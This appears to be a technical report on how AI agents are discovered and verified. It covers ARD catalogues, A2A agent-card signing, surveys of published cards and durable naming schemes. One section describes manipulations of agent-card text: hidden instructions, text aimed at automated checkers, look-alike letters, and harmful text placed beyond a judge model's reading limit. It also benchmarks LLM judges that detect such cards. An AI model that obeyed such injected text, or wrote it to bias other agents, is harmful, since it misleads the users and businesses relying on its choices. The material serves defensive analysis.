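Anyone can list `urn:air:acme.example:finance:approver` in a catalogue on their own website and link it to their own server. To guard against such impersonation, an entry can include a "trust manifest" containing a second identifier that the publisher can prove it controls with a key, such as `did:web:acme.example` or an address on Acme's website. The domain in this identifier must match the one in the agent's name. The publisher can also sign the manifest.

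The trust manifest is optional in the May version, so many entries will not have one. A registry or supplier can still check these entries by fetching the catalogue directly from acme.example and seeing whether the same entry is there. The August version has a separate section on tying a publisher to its domain.

The signature provides less protection than it appears to. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes two weaknesses. The first is that the most obvious place for Acme's public key is its own website, next to the catalogue. An intruder who can change the catalogue can usually also replace the key and sign the altered manifest to match. The supplier's check then succeeds, even though Acme would have added the signature to expose this kind of tampering.

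The second weakness is that the signature covers only the manifest. The intruder can replace the link to Acme's card with a link to a hostile server without changing the manifest or the key, and the old signature will still be valid. A dishonest registry can do the same in its copy of Acme's entry.

specification.website used to sign its own catalogue and then stopped. Its argument is that HTTPS already shows that the file came from the domain, so a signature with a key from the same domain adds no further guarantee. That is right for a file that the supplier fetches directly. A signature over the entire entry would still be useful for the copies that registries hold, but ARD's signature does not cover the entry.

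Keeping the key somewhere that an intruder on the web server cannot reach breaks the circle. It could be in a DNS record with a DNSSEC signature, on separate machines, or in the supplier's own files from an earlier contact. Email already uses this separation, since mail servers sign outgoing messages and recipients find the public key in the sender's DNS. The key in Nemethi's record and the hash in DNS-AID do the same for agents, but they do not help if an intruder takes over Acme's account with its DNS provider and can replace the key, the hash and the endpoint together. did:web and Rodriguez's key file are as exposed as ARD's to a break-in at the web server.

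### How many sites publish a catalogue

GitHub and Hugging Face already run search services that use ARD, and Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* promises support in Google's platform for agents. So far, there are few catalogues to search. API Evangelist, a website about programming interfaces, checked 43,834 domains and found nine that published a catalogue. One site pointed to its catalogue from `robots.txt`, one from its home page, and none through DNS.

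Some of the nine had errors that came from ARD's own documentation. Two still used `urn:ai`, and Airtable's catalogue contained a field that the project had dropped but still described on its website. The project had not marked any version as an official release, and four of its documents had conflicting version numbers. A company could therefore follow the instructions carefully and still publish an invalid file.

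API Evangelist's count depends on which domains it chose, and the scheme was only months old. The count still shows that a supplier searching through ARD today would search very few companies, unless the registry also drew on other sources.

### The IETF survey and DAWN

Jimenez and colleagues, who work for Ericsson, compared 15 mechanisms for finding agents in July 2026. They asked which of five situations each was designed for:

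| Situation | Example | Mechanisms designed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Curated set | an application that comes with its own tools | 3 |
| Local context | agents on one company's network | 6 |
| Known partner | a supplier that knows Acme's domain | 8 |
| Federated consortium | a supply chain whose members share their directories | 2 |
| Free-form search | a supplier that needs any freight insurer | 4 |

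No mechanism was designed for all five. The standard list of a site's interfaces at `/.well-known/api-catalog` and the Agent Directory came closest. Each was designed for three and partly covered the other two. Jimenez also designed the Agent Directory, so the comparison is not fully independent. The comparison leaves out DAN and ARD, which were only weeks old. ARD would probably count for both the known partner and free-form search.

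The survey identifies eight gaps, one of which is that no mechanism covers all five situations. Two others are that there is no standard for finding agents by what they do, and that directories built by different groups cannot exchange entries. ARD directly addresses the first of these two and, because its registries share a search call, partly addresses the second.

Every project also has its own format for describing agents, so software that can read one description may not be able to read another. And when an agent's file on a website changes, clients that downloaded it earlier receive no notice. If Acme lowered its agent's invoice limit from €10,000 to €5,000, a supplier with an old copy might submit an invoice for €6,000 and learn of the change only when the agent rejected it.

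The fifth gap is that no standard connects control of a domain to whether the agent should be trusted. The other two gaps matter less for Acme. Mobile phone networks are designing their own system for agents, with no link to A2A or MCP, and people are claiming names under `/.well-known/` without proper specifications. The expert who reviews names for the IETF's list had received such claims for `agents.json`, `ai.txt` and `/.well-known/ai`.

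Jimenez and colleagues wrote the survey for DAWN when it was still only a proposed IETF working group. The IETF has since approved it, under the shorter name Discovery of Agents With Names. The July plan was for documents on terminology, the problem, the requirements and the gaps, so the group may take a long time to settle on a mechanism. Its charter excludes evaluating trust, so it will not close the fifth gap. Nemethi submitted the September version of Agent Identity and Discovery for the group to consider. That draft, DNS-AID and DAN are all individual proposals, which the IETF has not endorsed.

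### For and against relying on domains

The main advantage of domains is that the system for allocating them already exists, so nobody has to set up an authority like the one the first Agent Name Service needed. Agentic Resource Discovery also argues that central directories become gatekeepers. With domain-based names, anyone can collect the entries and run a search service without a naming committee. If a search service closes, Acme's catalogue stays on Acme's website, and another service can collect it.

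Companies also have DNS providers, web servers and staff who know how to run them. Suppliers may already have Acme's domain from contracts and emails, which helps them spot a look-alike domain.

This works less well for people without a domain. In ARD's examples, an independent developer called Alice publishes under other companies' domains, which in the current form would give names like `urn:air:github.com:alice-dev:pptx-creator`. This name identifies GitHub as the publisher. Alice cannot put a key on github.com, so she cannot provide a trust manifest with a matching domain, and she would lose the name if GitHub closed her account. A domain costs only about ten dollars a year, but she would also have to maintain it. A registry could check her GitHub account instead, as the MCP Registry does, but she would then depend on both the registry and GitHub.

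The example also shows how one publisher can represent many agents. A supplier that filters its search by the publisher `github.com` gets agents from every developer who uses that name, and GitHub's reputation is not evidence about any of them. Large companies have a milder form of the problem. If an advertising agency maintains Acme's website, it can edit the catalogue entry for an agent that approves payments. Acme can give its finance department control over its own subdomain, but the agency would still control ARD's single file for acme.example.

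Domains also do not limit the power of search services. Each service can apply its own rules for trust, ranking and access, as Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) acknowledges. ARD does not fix how a registry calculates its scores, and a company writes its own sample queries, so it has a reason to write whatever will rank well. Ranking could matter more here than on the web. In ARD's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the search service passes only the best two or three results to the language model. A person may scroll down to the fourth insurer on a page, but the model would never receive that result. Some of the companies behind ARD also run large search services and sell their own agents. A supplier can compare the results of several registries, if several good ones exist.

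The most immediate problem is the number of schemes. To reach every supplier, Acme would need an SVCB record, a text record at `_agent`, Verisign's two records, an agent card, an ARD catalogue and perhaps a DID file. Small differences in naming add to the work. `_agent` and `_agents` are different names in DNS, and ARD's `type` field is called `mediaType` in AI Catalog, the format on which ARD builds. specification.website recommends including both fields. Sources also disagree about who governs ARD. specification.website places it under the Linux Foundation, while API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* reports that only AI Catalog is there and that ARD has no foundation or charter of its own.

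Several of these records and files can contain the agent's endpoint. If they all give the cloud provider's hostname, Acme has to edit each one when it moves the agent, and a supplier that reads one Acme forgot to edit will send invoices to the old host. Saltzer criticised the ARPANET's labels for the same fault. Acme can avoid this by using `agents.acme.example` everywhere and changing only the DNS record that connects this hostname to a machine.

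## November 2026: What published agent cards contain and what can be verified

Acme's card has so far been accurate, complete and easy to find, but real agent cards vary much more. Two projects counted them in 2026, and their results give some idea of what a supplier's agent would find on the open web.

### 310 cards from 36.1 million domains

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) tried to fetch an agent card over HTTPS from each of 36.1 million registered domains taken from the March 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept only replies that had all eight fields that version 1.0 of A2A makes mandatory, which removed error pages and unrelated files. That left 310 different cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

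Two annotators then independently labelled every card benign, suspicious or malicious, judging only its contents and not the agent's behaviour. They agreed on 300 of the 310 cards. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the high chance of agreeing by accident when most cards are benign, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. All ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious, and the annotators settled them by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign (91%), 27 suspicious (9%) and one malicious.

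The probe probably missed many cards. If the software tried only the registered domain, it would have found a card at `acme.example` but not one at `agents.acme.example`. A card in the version 0.3 format lacks one of the eight fields, so the software would have thrown it away.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues do not report how many of the 310 cards had a signature or required a login. Both are optional, so a card can pass their check without either. A short program could count both in the same files, and the number of signed cards would show how far a supplier could insist on signatures.

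### The APIs.io index and its rules

APIs.io, a directory of programming interfaces, keeps an index of agent cards. In September 2026, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* listed 421 providers with a card and classed 258 of them as conformant. Another 124 failed a check, and 36 still had their card at the address that A2A dropped in 2025. The remaining three providers are not explained.

| | Domain probe | APIs.io index |
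|---|---|---|
| Starting point | domains from a general web crawl | providers in the directory |
| Cards found | 310 | 421 |
| Cards that break the project's rules | thrown away | counted and graded |
| `supportedInterfaces` field | mandatory | an error |

The index found more cards in a much smaller population because companies that offer APIs are more likely to run agents. It also counted faulty cards. Neither project drew a random sample of A2A agents, so neither figure can be used to estimate how many exist.

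The last row of the table matters for the figure of 258. The index's stated standard is version 1.0, but it applies version 0.3 rules by treating `supportedInterfaces` as a mistake for `additionalInterfaces` and failing any card without a `protocolVersion`. In version 1.0, as Ghumare explains, `supportedInterfaces` replaced the old single `url`, and Google Cloud marks the field as required in its reference. The protocol version moved inside each interface. Acme's valid version 1.0 card would therefore fail the index's test on both counts.

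Ten of the first 14 cards that the index lists as conformant are labelled version 0.3, the older format. APIs.io concludes that the format is fragmenting faster than it is spreading, but some of the 124 cards that failed may be correct version 1.0 cards.

*The A2A CLI turns any script into an agent* (2026) describes an October test of the A2A project's official command-line client on APIs.io's own agent card. The client rejected the card because it put two OAuth login methods in one security scheme, and version 1.0 allows only one. The APIs.io directory had been counting that card as present.

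In November, Lane (2026) referred to 934 conformant cards in *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish*. If that figure comes from the same index, the count more than tripled in two months. New cards, a larger directory or corrected rules could each explain part of the rise.

Many of these cards contain little useful information. Lane (2026), in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, reports that most companies in a series of comparisons have a card with one generic skill, served by the company that hosts their documentation. Lane's examples include X, Scale AI and Labelbox. A supplier's agent that found such a card at Acme would learn nothing about invoices. Lane reports that Siemens, by contrast, runs its own A2A agent.

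Some small sellers are at the other extreme, with very long skill lists. Sirenic, which has the most skills in the APIs.io index, advertises 116, mostly paid lookups in official company registers. The first 14 providers listed account for more than a quarter of the index's 2,667 skills.

### Use by AI firms and large platforms

*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that five of 22 AI firms use A2A. This count depends heavily on which firms are included and on whether "use" means selling an agent, publishing a card or offering a library.

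Other figures look better for A2A but don't show how many firms run A2A agents. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the main backers of the Agentic AI Foundation, which grew from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 between December 2025 and August 2026. The foundation also hosts MCP, so a firm may have joined for that reason and have no A2A agent. A2A Protocol lists built-in support from Google, Amazon and Microsoft's cloud platforms and says that A2A runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but it gives no numbers.

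Download counts are also hard to interpret. According to veda.ng, a personal site that compares A2A with MCP, a developer who installs a large AI toolkit can add to MCP's count without writing an MCP server. The site also reports a check of 28 domains, which found no discovery files for either protocol on leading websites.

These findings are compatible because a company can run A2A between its own systems, as Eon does, without publishing a public card. A2A may be fairly common inside companies and their cloud platforms while public cards remain rare. However, the evidence for private use comes mostly from people who promote the protocol.

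### How Acme signs its card

Security researchers raised the danger of forged cards in the month A2A appeared, when Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol*, described an attacker who puts a false card on a malicious domain to hijack tasks and steal data. Version 0.3 added an optional signature, and version 1.0 fixed the exact procedure. Acme's software would go through these steps:

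1. It leaves out the card's `signatures` field, because a signature can't cover itself, and removes fields that hold only a default value, unless A2A marks them as required or optional. If Acme explicitly sets the optional `streaming` capability to false, for example, that setting stays in the signed text.
2. It puts the rest into canonical form, which means that it sorts the field names, removes spaces and writes text and numbers in one fixed way.
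3. It writes a short header with the algorithm, a label for the key and, if Acme wants, the address of a file that contains the public key.
4. It encodes the header and the card, joins them with a dot and signs the result with Acme's private key.
5. It adds the header and the signature to the card, and Acme publishes the public key.

After step 2, the first endpoint on Acme's card looks like this:

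```
{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC","protocolVersion":"1.0","tenant":"approver","url":"https://agents.acme.example/a2a/rpc"}
```

To check the card, the supplier's software repeats steps 1 and 2 on the copy it received, finds the public key that matches the label and tests the signature.

The canonical form is necessary because programs write the same JSON data differently. *car-a2a 0.6.0*, the docs.rs documentation of an A2A library, gives the example of Rust and Python libraries that order fields differently. Without the canonical form, the supplier's software would compute different bytes from Acme's and reject a genuine card. This can still happen if one program drops an empty field in step 1 and the other keeps it.

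### One altered endpoint

Suppose an intruder breaks into a registry that holds a copy of Acme's card and changes `agents.acme.example` to `agents.acme-pay.example`, leaving the name, skills and login details unchanged. Palo Alto Networks calls this shadowing, according to Ghumare. A supplier that trusted the copy would log in at Acme's real login server, then send its access token and the invoice to the intruder. The intruder might be able to use the token at Acme's real endpoint until it expired.

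The signature exposes the change because, although only four characters differ, the old signature no longer matches the card. *Card Signing*, the manual for the agent-building toolkit AG2, shows that the software then refuses to connect and reports that it found no valid signature. The software gives the same message when the supplier has the wrong key or does not allow the algorithm, so the supplier cannot tell an attack from a configuration mistake from the error alone.

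*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that A2A makes signing optional and recommends that clients verify signatures when they are present. The intruder can get an altered card past a client that does only this by deleting the signature. AG2's software avoids the problem by refusing every unsigned card once a developer turns verification on, but the supplier then can't use agents whose operators don't sign their cards. A reasonable compromise is to record which companies sign their cards and reject any unsigned card from them.

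The intruder could also sign the altered card with a new key and put that key's address in the header. The signature would then be mathematically correct.

### Where the supplier gets the key

In Ghumare's sample code, the header contains the address of a key file on the agent's own host. If the supplier's software fetches a key from whatever address the header contains, an attacker can supply their own key. The supplier therefore has to establish, independently of the header, which key, or at least which domain, to expect for Acme.

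If the client checking the card's signature accepts only keys from acme.example, an intruder in the registry cannot pass off a forged card, because breaking into the registry does not give access to Acme's website. An intruder on Acme's web server could still replace both the card and the key, as with signed catalogues, unless Acme publishes the key elsewhere.

AG2 leaves the choice to the developer, who writes a small function that supplies the key. In the manual's example, the function returns a key the developer already has. That suits Acme and a regular supplier, who can exchange keys when they sign a contract, but it doesn't help the same supplier with a freight insurer it has just found, because the supplier has no earlier key to compare. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) makes the related criticism that A2A is more exposed to impersonation during discovery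 because it lacks central verification or an enforced chain of trust.

*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* lists other decisions for the client, including which signers and algorithms to accept and what to do when a key is revoked. AG2's software accepts a card if at least one of its signatures is valid, so when Acme changes keys, it can sign with both the old and new ones while its suppliers switch. Revocation matters if the old key is stolen, because forged cards signed with it will keep passing at every supplier that still trusts it.

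Old cards are a problem even when nothing has been stolen. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list the card's 14 fields, and none is an expiry date. A registry can therefore keep handing out last year's card after Acme has lowered its invoice limit, and the card's signature will still be valid.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

People often call a card "verified" without saying what somebody verified. At least four separate claims are at stake when the supplier's agent reads Acme's card:

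| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| acme.example published this card | a download from acme.example over HTTPS, or a signature with a key tied to that domain | whether this is the Acme the supplier means |
| Nobody has altered it | HTTPS for a direct download; a signature for a copy | whether the card is out of date |
| The agent has the skills on the card | trial tasks, an auditor's attestation, earlier results | how it handles other tasks |
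| The agent will behave well | limits on its access, monitoring and a contract reduce the possible damage | its future behaviour |

Domain names, HTTPS and signatures address the first two claims, which are about a file, but not the other two, which are about a program. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that an authentic, correctly signed card can still advertise false skills or contain text written to mislead a client. Similarly, Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* notes that controlling a DNS domain does not prove that somebody has legal authority or permission to act for someone else, or that an agent is safe when it runs.

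The supplier can test a skill by using it, for example by submitting one small invoice and checking whether Acme pays on the stated date. Macaroon Network, a marketplace listed in the APIs.io index, advertises a more formal version, in which a seller gets its money only if the result passes a test set in advance. This works for tasks whose results software can check, such as converting a file. It is harder to apply to freight insurance, where the buyer can't learn whether the insurer pays until a shipment is lost.

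An agent that behaves well in a trial may not do so later. The operator could replace the language model the next day, or the agent could handle small invoices honestly but misuse the supplier's prices. For such cases, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that each side report which legal instrument its agent applied and what it decided, and that a separate system record any mismatch or missing report against both parties. These records could help settle a dispute, but only after the event, and two matching reports could both be false.

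### How card text can sway the choice of agent

The text of agent cards goes into the client model's prompt, often without anyone reading it, so it can influence which agent the model chooses. If the supplier's agent is comparing five freight insurers, each insurer has written part of that prompt. A dishonest insurer can use its card to try to influence the choice before anyone has contacted its agent.

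Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort such manipulations into ten types with three aims. Some push the model towards one agent, for instance with hidden instructions, invented accuracy figures or text aimed at an automated safety checker. Others misdescribe what the agent does. For example, an agent presented as a weather service may also offer to move cryptocurrency, or several harmless-looking skills may be dangerous when a client combines them. The rest hide the manipulation by replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, burying the important sentence in a long text, leaving out or contradicting details, or disguising where an endpoint leads.

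The one malicious card in the survey belonged to a cryptocurrency service. Its description mixed ordinary marketing text with a request to be the top recommendation whenever somebody wanted an agent of that kind. The description contained no explicit command, so it looked much like an advertisement.

This is also why the annotators disagreed mostly about mild cases. A claim that an agent is the leading tool in its industry may be a nuisance on a website that people read, but on an agent card it may win business when a model ranks the candidates. Law-abiding companies therefore also have a reason to exaggerate.

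### Testing automatic checks with SECCARD

The same team built SECCARD, which checks a card before the client's main model reads it. SECCARD first confirms that the card has the mandatory fields. It then applies fixed rules to detect signs such as instructions, superlatives, look-alike letters and private network addresses. The rules add up to a score, and a card is rated suspicious at 3 to 7 and malicious at 8 or more.

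A separate language model, the judge, also reads the card and gives a verdict. It has no tools or memory, so an instruction that misleads it cannot make it act. It reads at most 6 kilobytes of each card, which covers all the relevant text in over 95% of the 310 cards. An attacker could put harmful text after that point, where the client's main model might still read it. Only the fixed rules could catch this, and one of them flags unusually long descriptions.

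The team tested nine judges on three sets of cards. The first was the 310 real cards, with the 28 suspicious and malicious ones counted together as untrusted. The second had 60 harmless real cards and 600 attacks, made by altering each harmless card in ten ways, one for each type of manipulation. The third had 260 attack cards that a language model wrote from scratch.

| Judge | Untrusted real cards caught | Harmless real cards flagged | Altered cards caught | Synthetic cards caught |
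|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 100.0% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 42.7% |
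| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 25.8% |

The team's headline result is that GPT-5.5 scored 97.0% on the altered cards, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. That is one mistake on 60 unaltered cards, too small a sample for a precise estimate. On the full set of 282 harmless real cards, the same judge flagged 14, or 5.0%. It also caught 25 of the 28 untrusted real cards, so more than a third of the 39 cards it flagged were harmless. These figures are a better guide for a company that wants to screen real cards, although 28 untrusted cards are also a small sample.

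The synthetic set contained no harmless cards, so a judge that called every card malicious would have scored 100%. The scores show the differences between judges, but only the other two sets can be used to measure how many good agents each judge would reject. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4, for example, caught every untrusted real card but flagged almost half of the harmless ones.

The judge with the best average was not reliable on every type of attack. GPT-5.5 caught all the altered cards that used boasts to rise in the ranking, but only 86% of the synthetic ones. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 75% of the altered cards and 57% of the synthetic ones, and Phi-4 caught 17% of each.

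The card fields that the team lists as input for the judge include `url`, which held the endpoint in version 0.3, but not `supportedInterfaces`, which holds it in version 1.0. A judge limited to the listed fields would not receive the endpoint of a version 1.0 card.

All these tests measure whether a judge recognises a manipulated card. They do not measure how often such a card would change a client's choice. The team left attackers who adapt to the checker for future work. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe two related projects that come closer to measuring the effect on clients. Deshmukh and colleagues showed in a controlled test that altered cards can redirect a client to an attacker's endpoint. A2ASecBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests whether A2A systems withstand six classes of attack. Two of these work through cards, one by spoofing them and the other by hiding what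 an agent can really do.

### What the remedies cost

Screening every card before use takes little computing time. GPT-5.5 took about 4.5 seconds a card, and some of the simplest checks need no language model. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, which documents a set of automated website checks, treats an invalid signature and an endpoint that does not follow A2A as severe faults. Screening takes more of people's time, since somebody has to review the flagged cards or accept the loss of good suppliers. Cards also have to be screened again whenever they change, because otherwise an operator could pass with a harmless card and replace it the next day.

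A curated list moves this work to whoever keeps the list. It suits a company that deals with a few dozen known partners, and it keeps text from unknown agents away from the model. But it excludes newcomers, and it still admits a trusted company after an intruder has replaced that company's card. The curator's rules can also be wrong or very strict. In *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026), APIs.io attributes 53 exclusions to a single missing field. A list that follows outdated rules, as the APIs.io index did in September, may leave out the suppliers that upgraded first.

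Audits are the most direct way to check skills without doing business first. An auditor can run hundreds of test invoices through Acme's agent, which one supplier could not reasonably do. Someone has to pay for the audit, and small firms may not be able to. The result applies only to the version tested, so an agent that is updated often needs frequent audits, or suppliers must rely on outdated ones.

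Reputation costs less, because it uses records of the agent's past work. It favours established agents, because a new insurer with better terms would have no record. An operator with a bad record can start again under a cheap new domain, and a group of companies can praise one another's agents. Ratings are harder to fake if each one comes with proof of a paid transaction, but the firms would then reveal who they trade with.

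Whichever of these measures the supplier uses, it can also limit its losses by giving an unfamiliar agent little to misuse. It can send one invoice before sending a hundred, and issue an access token that gives access to one delivery record and expires the same day. This slows the first few transactions, but it is the only one of these measures that still helps when the card is genuine and its skills are real but the agent behaves badly.

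## What happens to an agent's name when it changes host, domain or owner

Everything the supplier has checked so far describes Acme's agent on the day of the check. Contracts, logs and stored settings keep using the agent's name for years, and in that time Acme may change almost everything behind it. Consider five events:

1. Acme replaces the server but keeps the same provider and domain.
2. Acme moves the agent to a new cloud provider.
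3. Acme renames itself and moves from acme.example to acmegroup.example.
4. Acme sells its invoicing business, including the agent, to an invented firm called Bexley.
5. Acme lets acme.example lapse, and a stranger registers it.

The table shows what happens to six kinds of name. "Domain-based name" covers DNS names, ARD identifiers and did:web. A key-history identifier is a hash of its owner's first signed record, and its owner signs every later change.

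| Kind of name | New server | New provider | New company domain | Sale to Bexley | Lapsed domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPA identifier | same | same | same, but shows the old domain | same | a stranger can use it |
| Agent card URL | same | same if on Acme's domain | new | new, or still on Acme's domain | leads to the stranger |
| Domain-based name | same | same | new | new, or still on Acme's domain | leads to the stranger |
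| agent:// | same | same | new | new | the stranger can sign for it |
| Content hash | same if the record's text is | same if the record's text is | new | new | identifies the old record, whose endpoint may be the stranger's |
| Key-history identifier | same | same | same | same, with new keys | the stranger cannot sign for it |

Acme can change servers or providers with little trouble if the agent's name contains Acme's own domain. A content hash of the agent's record also stays the same if the record gives the endpoint as `agents.acme.example`, because Acme can point that hostname at new machines without changing the record.

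FIPA software never looks up the domain in an agent's name, so if the company changed its domain, any supplier with a current address or resolver for the agent could keep using `approver@acme.example`. A newcomer who had only the name could not reach the agent.

After the same event, an auditor who compares the supplier's old and new logs would find the following:

| Kind of name | In the logs | What links the old and new entries |
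|---|---|---|
| FIPA identifier | one name | only the name, which nobody signed |
| Agent card URL | two URLs | the same key on both cards, if Acme signed them |
| Domain-based name | two names | a redirect or signed statement, if somebody saved it |
| agent:// | two names | a record that Acme has to make separately |
| Content hash | two hashes | matching signatures, if Acme signed both records |
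| Key-history identifier | one identifier | the signed history |

Whether a name should survive a sale depends on what the supplier agreed to. A lasting name is convenient if the contract is for a service, but it hides an important change of owner if the supplier agreed to show its prices only to Acme. An agent:// name ends with the sale, so somebody at the supplier has to approve Bexley. With a key-history identifier, Acme replaces its keys with Bexley's, which looks the same as a routine key replacement. Acme could also keep `approver.acme.example` and point it at Bexley's server, but then the supplier would not notice the sale and Bexley would depend on Acme's DNS.

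A lapsed domain is the worst case for most of these names, because control of the domain was the proof of identity, and a stranger who registers it gains that control. The stranger can get a certificate and publish a card, DNS records and a key file. The stranger's signature would fail against the supplier's stored copy of Acme's old key, but Rodriguez has verifiers fetch fresh keys when a check fails. The supplier's software would fetch the stranger's key from acme.example, try again and succeed. The supplier is safer if its software stops when it finds an unannounced new key. Otherwise, the logs would show two unrelated agents under one name, with nothing to mark the date of the change.

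Acme's cheapest precaution is to keep paying for the old domain, because the old name will remain in printed contracts after cached copies of it have expired.

### did:plc: a history in a central directory

The most widely used key-history identifier is did:plc (PLC stands for Public Ledger of Credentials). Bluesky developed it for accounts on its social network, which number over 40 million according to PLC Organization, a Swiss association. An identifier's record can list the URL of any service, so Acme could use did:plc for its agent.

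PLC Organization's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) sets out the steps for creating a name. Acme writes a first record containing its endpoint, its aliases and one to five rotation keys, which can authorise changes to the record. It signs this record and computes the SHA-256 hash of the result. The first 24 characters of the hash, written in a 32-character alphabet, follow the prefix `did:plc:` in the name, as in `did:plc:ewvi7nxzyoun6zhxrhs64oiz`. Each character carries 5 bits, so the name holds 120 bits of the hash, enough that nobody can feasibly construct a different first record with the same name.

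To move the agent, Acme writes a complete new record containing the new endpoint and the hash of the previous record, signs it with a rotation key and sends it to the directory. The directory checks the signature, adds a timestamp and stores the record. The name stays the same, and the move doesn't involve a domain.

The directory cannot forge a change because it does not have Acme's keys. It can, however, refuse a valid record, withhold one or, if two valid records follow the same predecessor, serve the wrong one. Anyone can download the full history of every identifier, so outsiders can audit the directory and keep copies. If the directory closed, people could still verify a copied did:plc history, whereas UDDI's keys became useless when its registry closed. But they would have to agree on where to send new records.

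Bluesky announced in 2025 that it would support an independent body to run the directory, and its *Creating an Independent Public Ledger of Credentials (PLC) Directory Organization* lists neutrality between vendors as an aim. In September 2026, PLC Organization (2026) reported that this body, an association, formally existed and had taken the first administrative steps towards operating the directory.

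After a theft, an agent's owner has 72 hours to undo the thief's changes, using a rotation key listed before the stolen one. Suppose Acme keeps its first key in a safe and its hosting provider uses the second. On Monday at 09:00, a thief with the second key replaces both keys and the endpoint. Acme has until Thursday at 09:00 to use the first key to sign a record that continues from the last legitimate record, and the directory will then discard the thief's. If the thief has the first key, Acme cannot undo the change this way. A supplier that sees new keys could therefore wait three days before sending a large invoice.

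If Acme loses every rotation key, nobody can ever change the record. The name will keep leading to the old endpoint, even after the provider has given that hostname to another customer. *Account recovery*, the help page for AT Protocol, the system Bluesky runs on, suggests that users without their own key may get help from their hosting provider or the directory. But the directory has no key to sign a correction with, so in practice only someone who holds a key can help.

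The provider often holds the keys. PLC Organization explains that Bluesky initially holds a new user's keys, though users can replace them with their own. If Acme left its only key with its provider, it would need the provider's cooperation to leave. The name's history is also permanently public, so a competitor could see every date on which Acme changed provider, even after Acme had deactivated the name.

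### did:webvh: a history on the owner's website

Curran, Jordan and colleagues, in *The did:webvh DID Method*, put the history in a file on the owner's own site. The name extends did:web with a hash of the first entry, 46 characters long. Shortened and with invented values, the file for Acme's agent might contain these two entries after the change of domain:

```
{"versionId": "1-QmA...",
 "versionTime": "2026-01-10T09:00:00Z",
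 "parameters": {"method": "did:webvh:1.0", "scid": "QmS...",
   "portable": true,
   "updateKeys": ["key 1"], "nextKeyHashes": ["hash of key 2"]},
 "state": {"id": "did:webvh:QmS...:acme.example:agents:approver"},
 "proof": ["signature with key 1"]}

{"versionId": "2-QmB...",
 "versionTime": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
 "parameters": {
   "updateKeys": ["key 2"], "nextKeyHashes": ["hash of key 3"]},
 "state": {"id": "did:webvh:QmS...:acmegroup.example:agents:approver",
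   "alsoKnownAs": ["did:webvh:QmS...:acme.example:agents:approver"]},
 "proof": ["signature with key 2"]}
```

`QmS...` is the hash that identifies the agent. Each `versionId` contains a number and a hash that also covers the previous entry's `versionId`, so altering an old entry would break the chain. Before accepting the move, the supplier's software checks that `QmS...` has not changed, that the old name appears under `alsoKnownAs` and that key 2 matches the hash in the first entry.

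Acme can move this way only if it set `portable` to true in the first entry. The default is false and no later entry can change it to true, so Acme has to allow for a change of domain from the start, even if it doesn't expect one.

The proof remains valid if Acme loses its domain, but the supplier may no longer be able to find it. The supplier's software turns the stored name into `https://acme.example/agents/approver/did.jsonl`. If Acme still has the domain, it can keep the current file there. If a stranger has it, the supplier needs another source, such as an independent server called a watcher, which keeps copies and looks them up by the hash. Curran and colleagues ask watchers to keep the last valid state indefinitely, even after the owner deletes the file.

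The stranger cannot add an entry to Acme's history, but could copy the old file and publish only the first entry, which is still valid. That entry could list an endpoint under acme.example, which the stranger now controls. A supplier that had seen the second entry would notice it was missing. A new supplier would notice only if it consulted a watcher or required the agent to sign a challenge with a key from the file.

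There is no central directory to reverse a theft, so Acme has to protect the name beforehand. In the example, key 2 could sign the second entry only because the first entry already contained key 2's hash. A thief who stole key 1 could not use it to take over the name. Acme can also appoint witnesses and require, say, two of three to approve every entry. Neither measure helps if Acme loses key 3 before using it, because it then cannot add a third entry or move the name from acmegroup.example. Acme can reduce this risk by publishing hashes of several spare keys and storing the keys in different places.

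### How long callers reach the old host

Even when the name survives, callers with stored copies of the old address keep using it. Suppose Acme moves its agent from cloud-one to cloud-two, and these invented lifetimes apply:

| Stored item | Lifetime |
|---|---|
| DNS record for `agents.acme.example` | 1 hour |
| Agent card in the supplier's software | 24 hours |
| Card copy in a registry | 7 days |
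| Access token | 12 hours |

Suppose also that the supplier's software reads the card only when it logs in, so it keeps using the same endpoint until its token expires.

If the card gives the endpoint as `agents.acme.example`, Acme changes one DNS record to move the agent to a new host, and all callers should have switched within about an hour. The card and the registry's copy of it stay correct.

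If the card gives cloud-one's hostname, Acme has to publish a new card. A supplier that downloaded the old card just before the change can use it to log in 24 hours later, then keep its token for another 12, which makes 36 hours. A supplier that uses the registry may get the old card on the last day of its lifetime:

7 × 24 + 24 + 12 = 204 hours, or eight and a half days.

Acme can shorten this by updating the registry itself, but other services may have copied the old entry, so it should plan for the longer period. A safe order would be:

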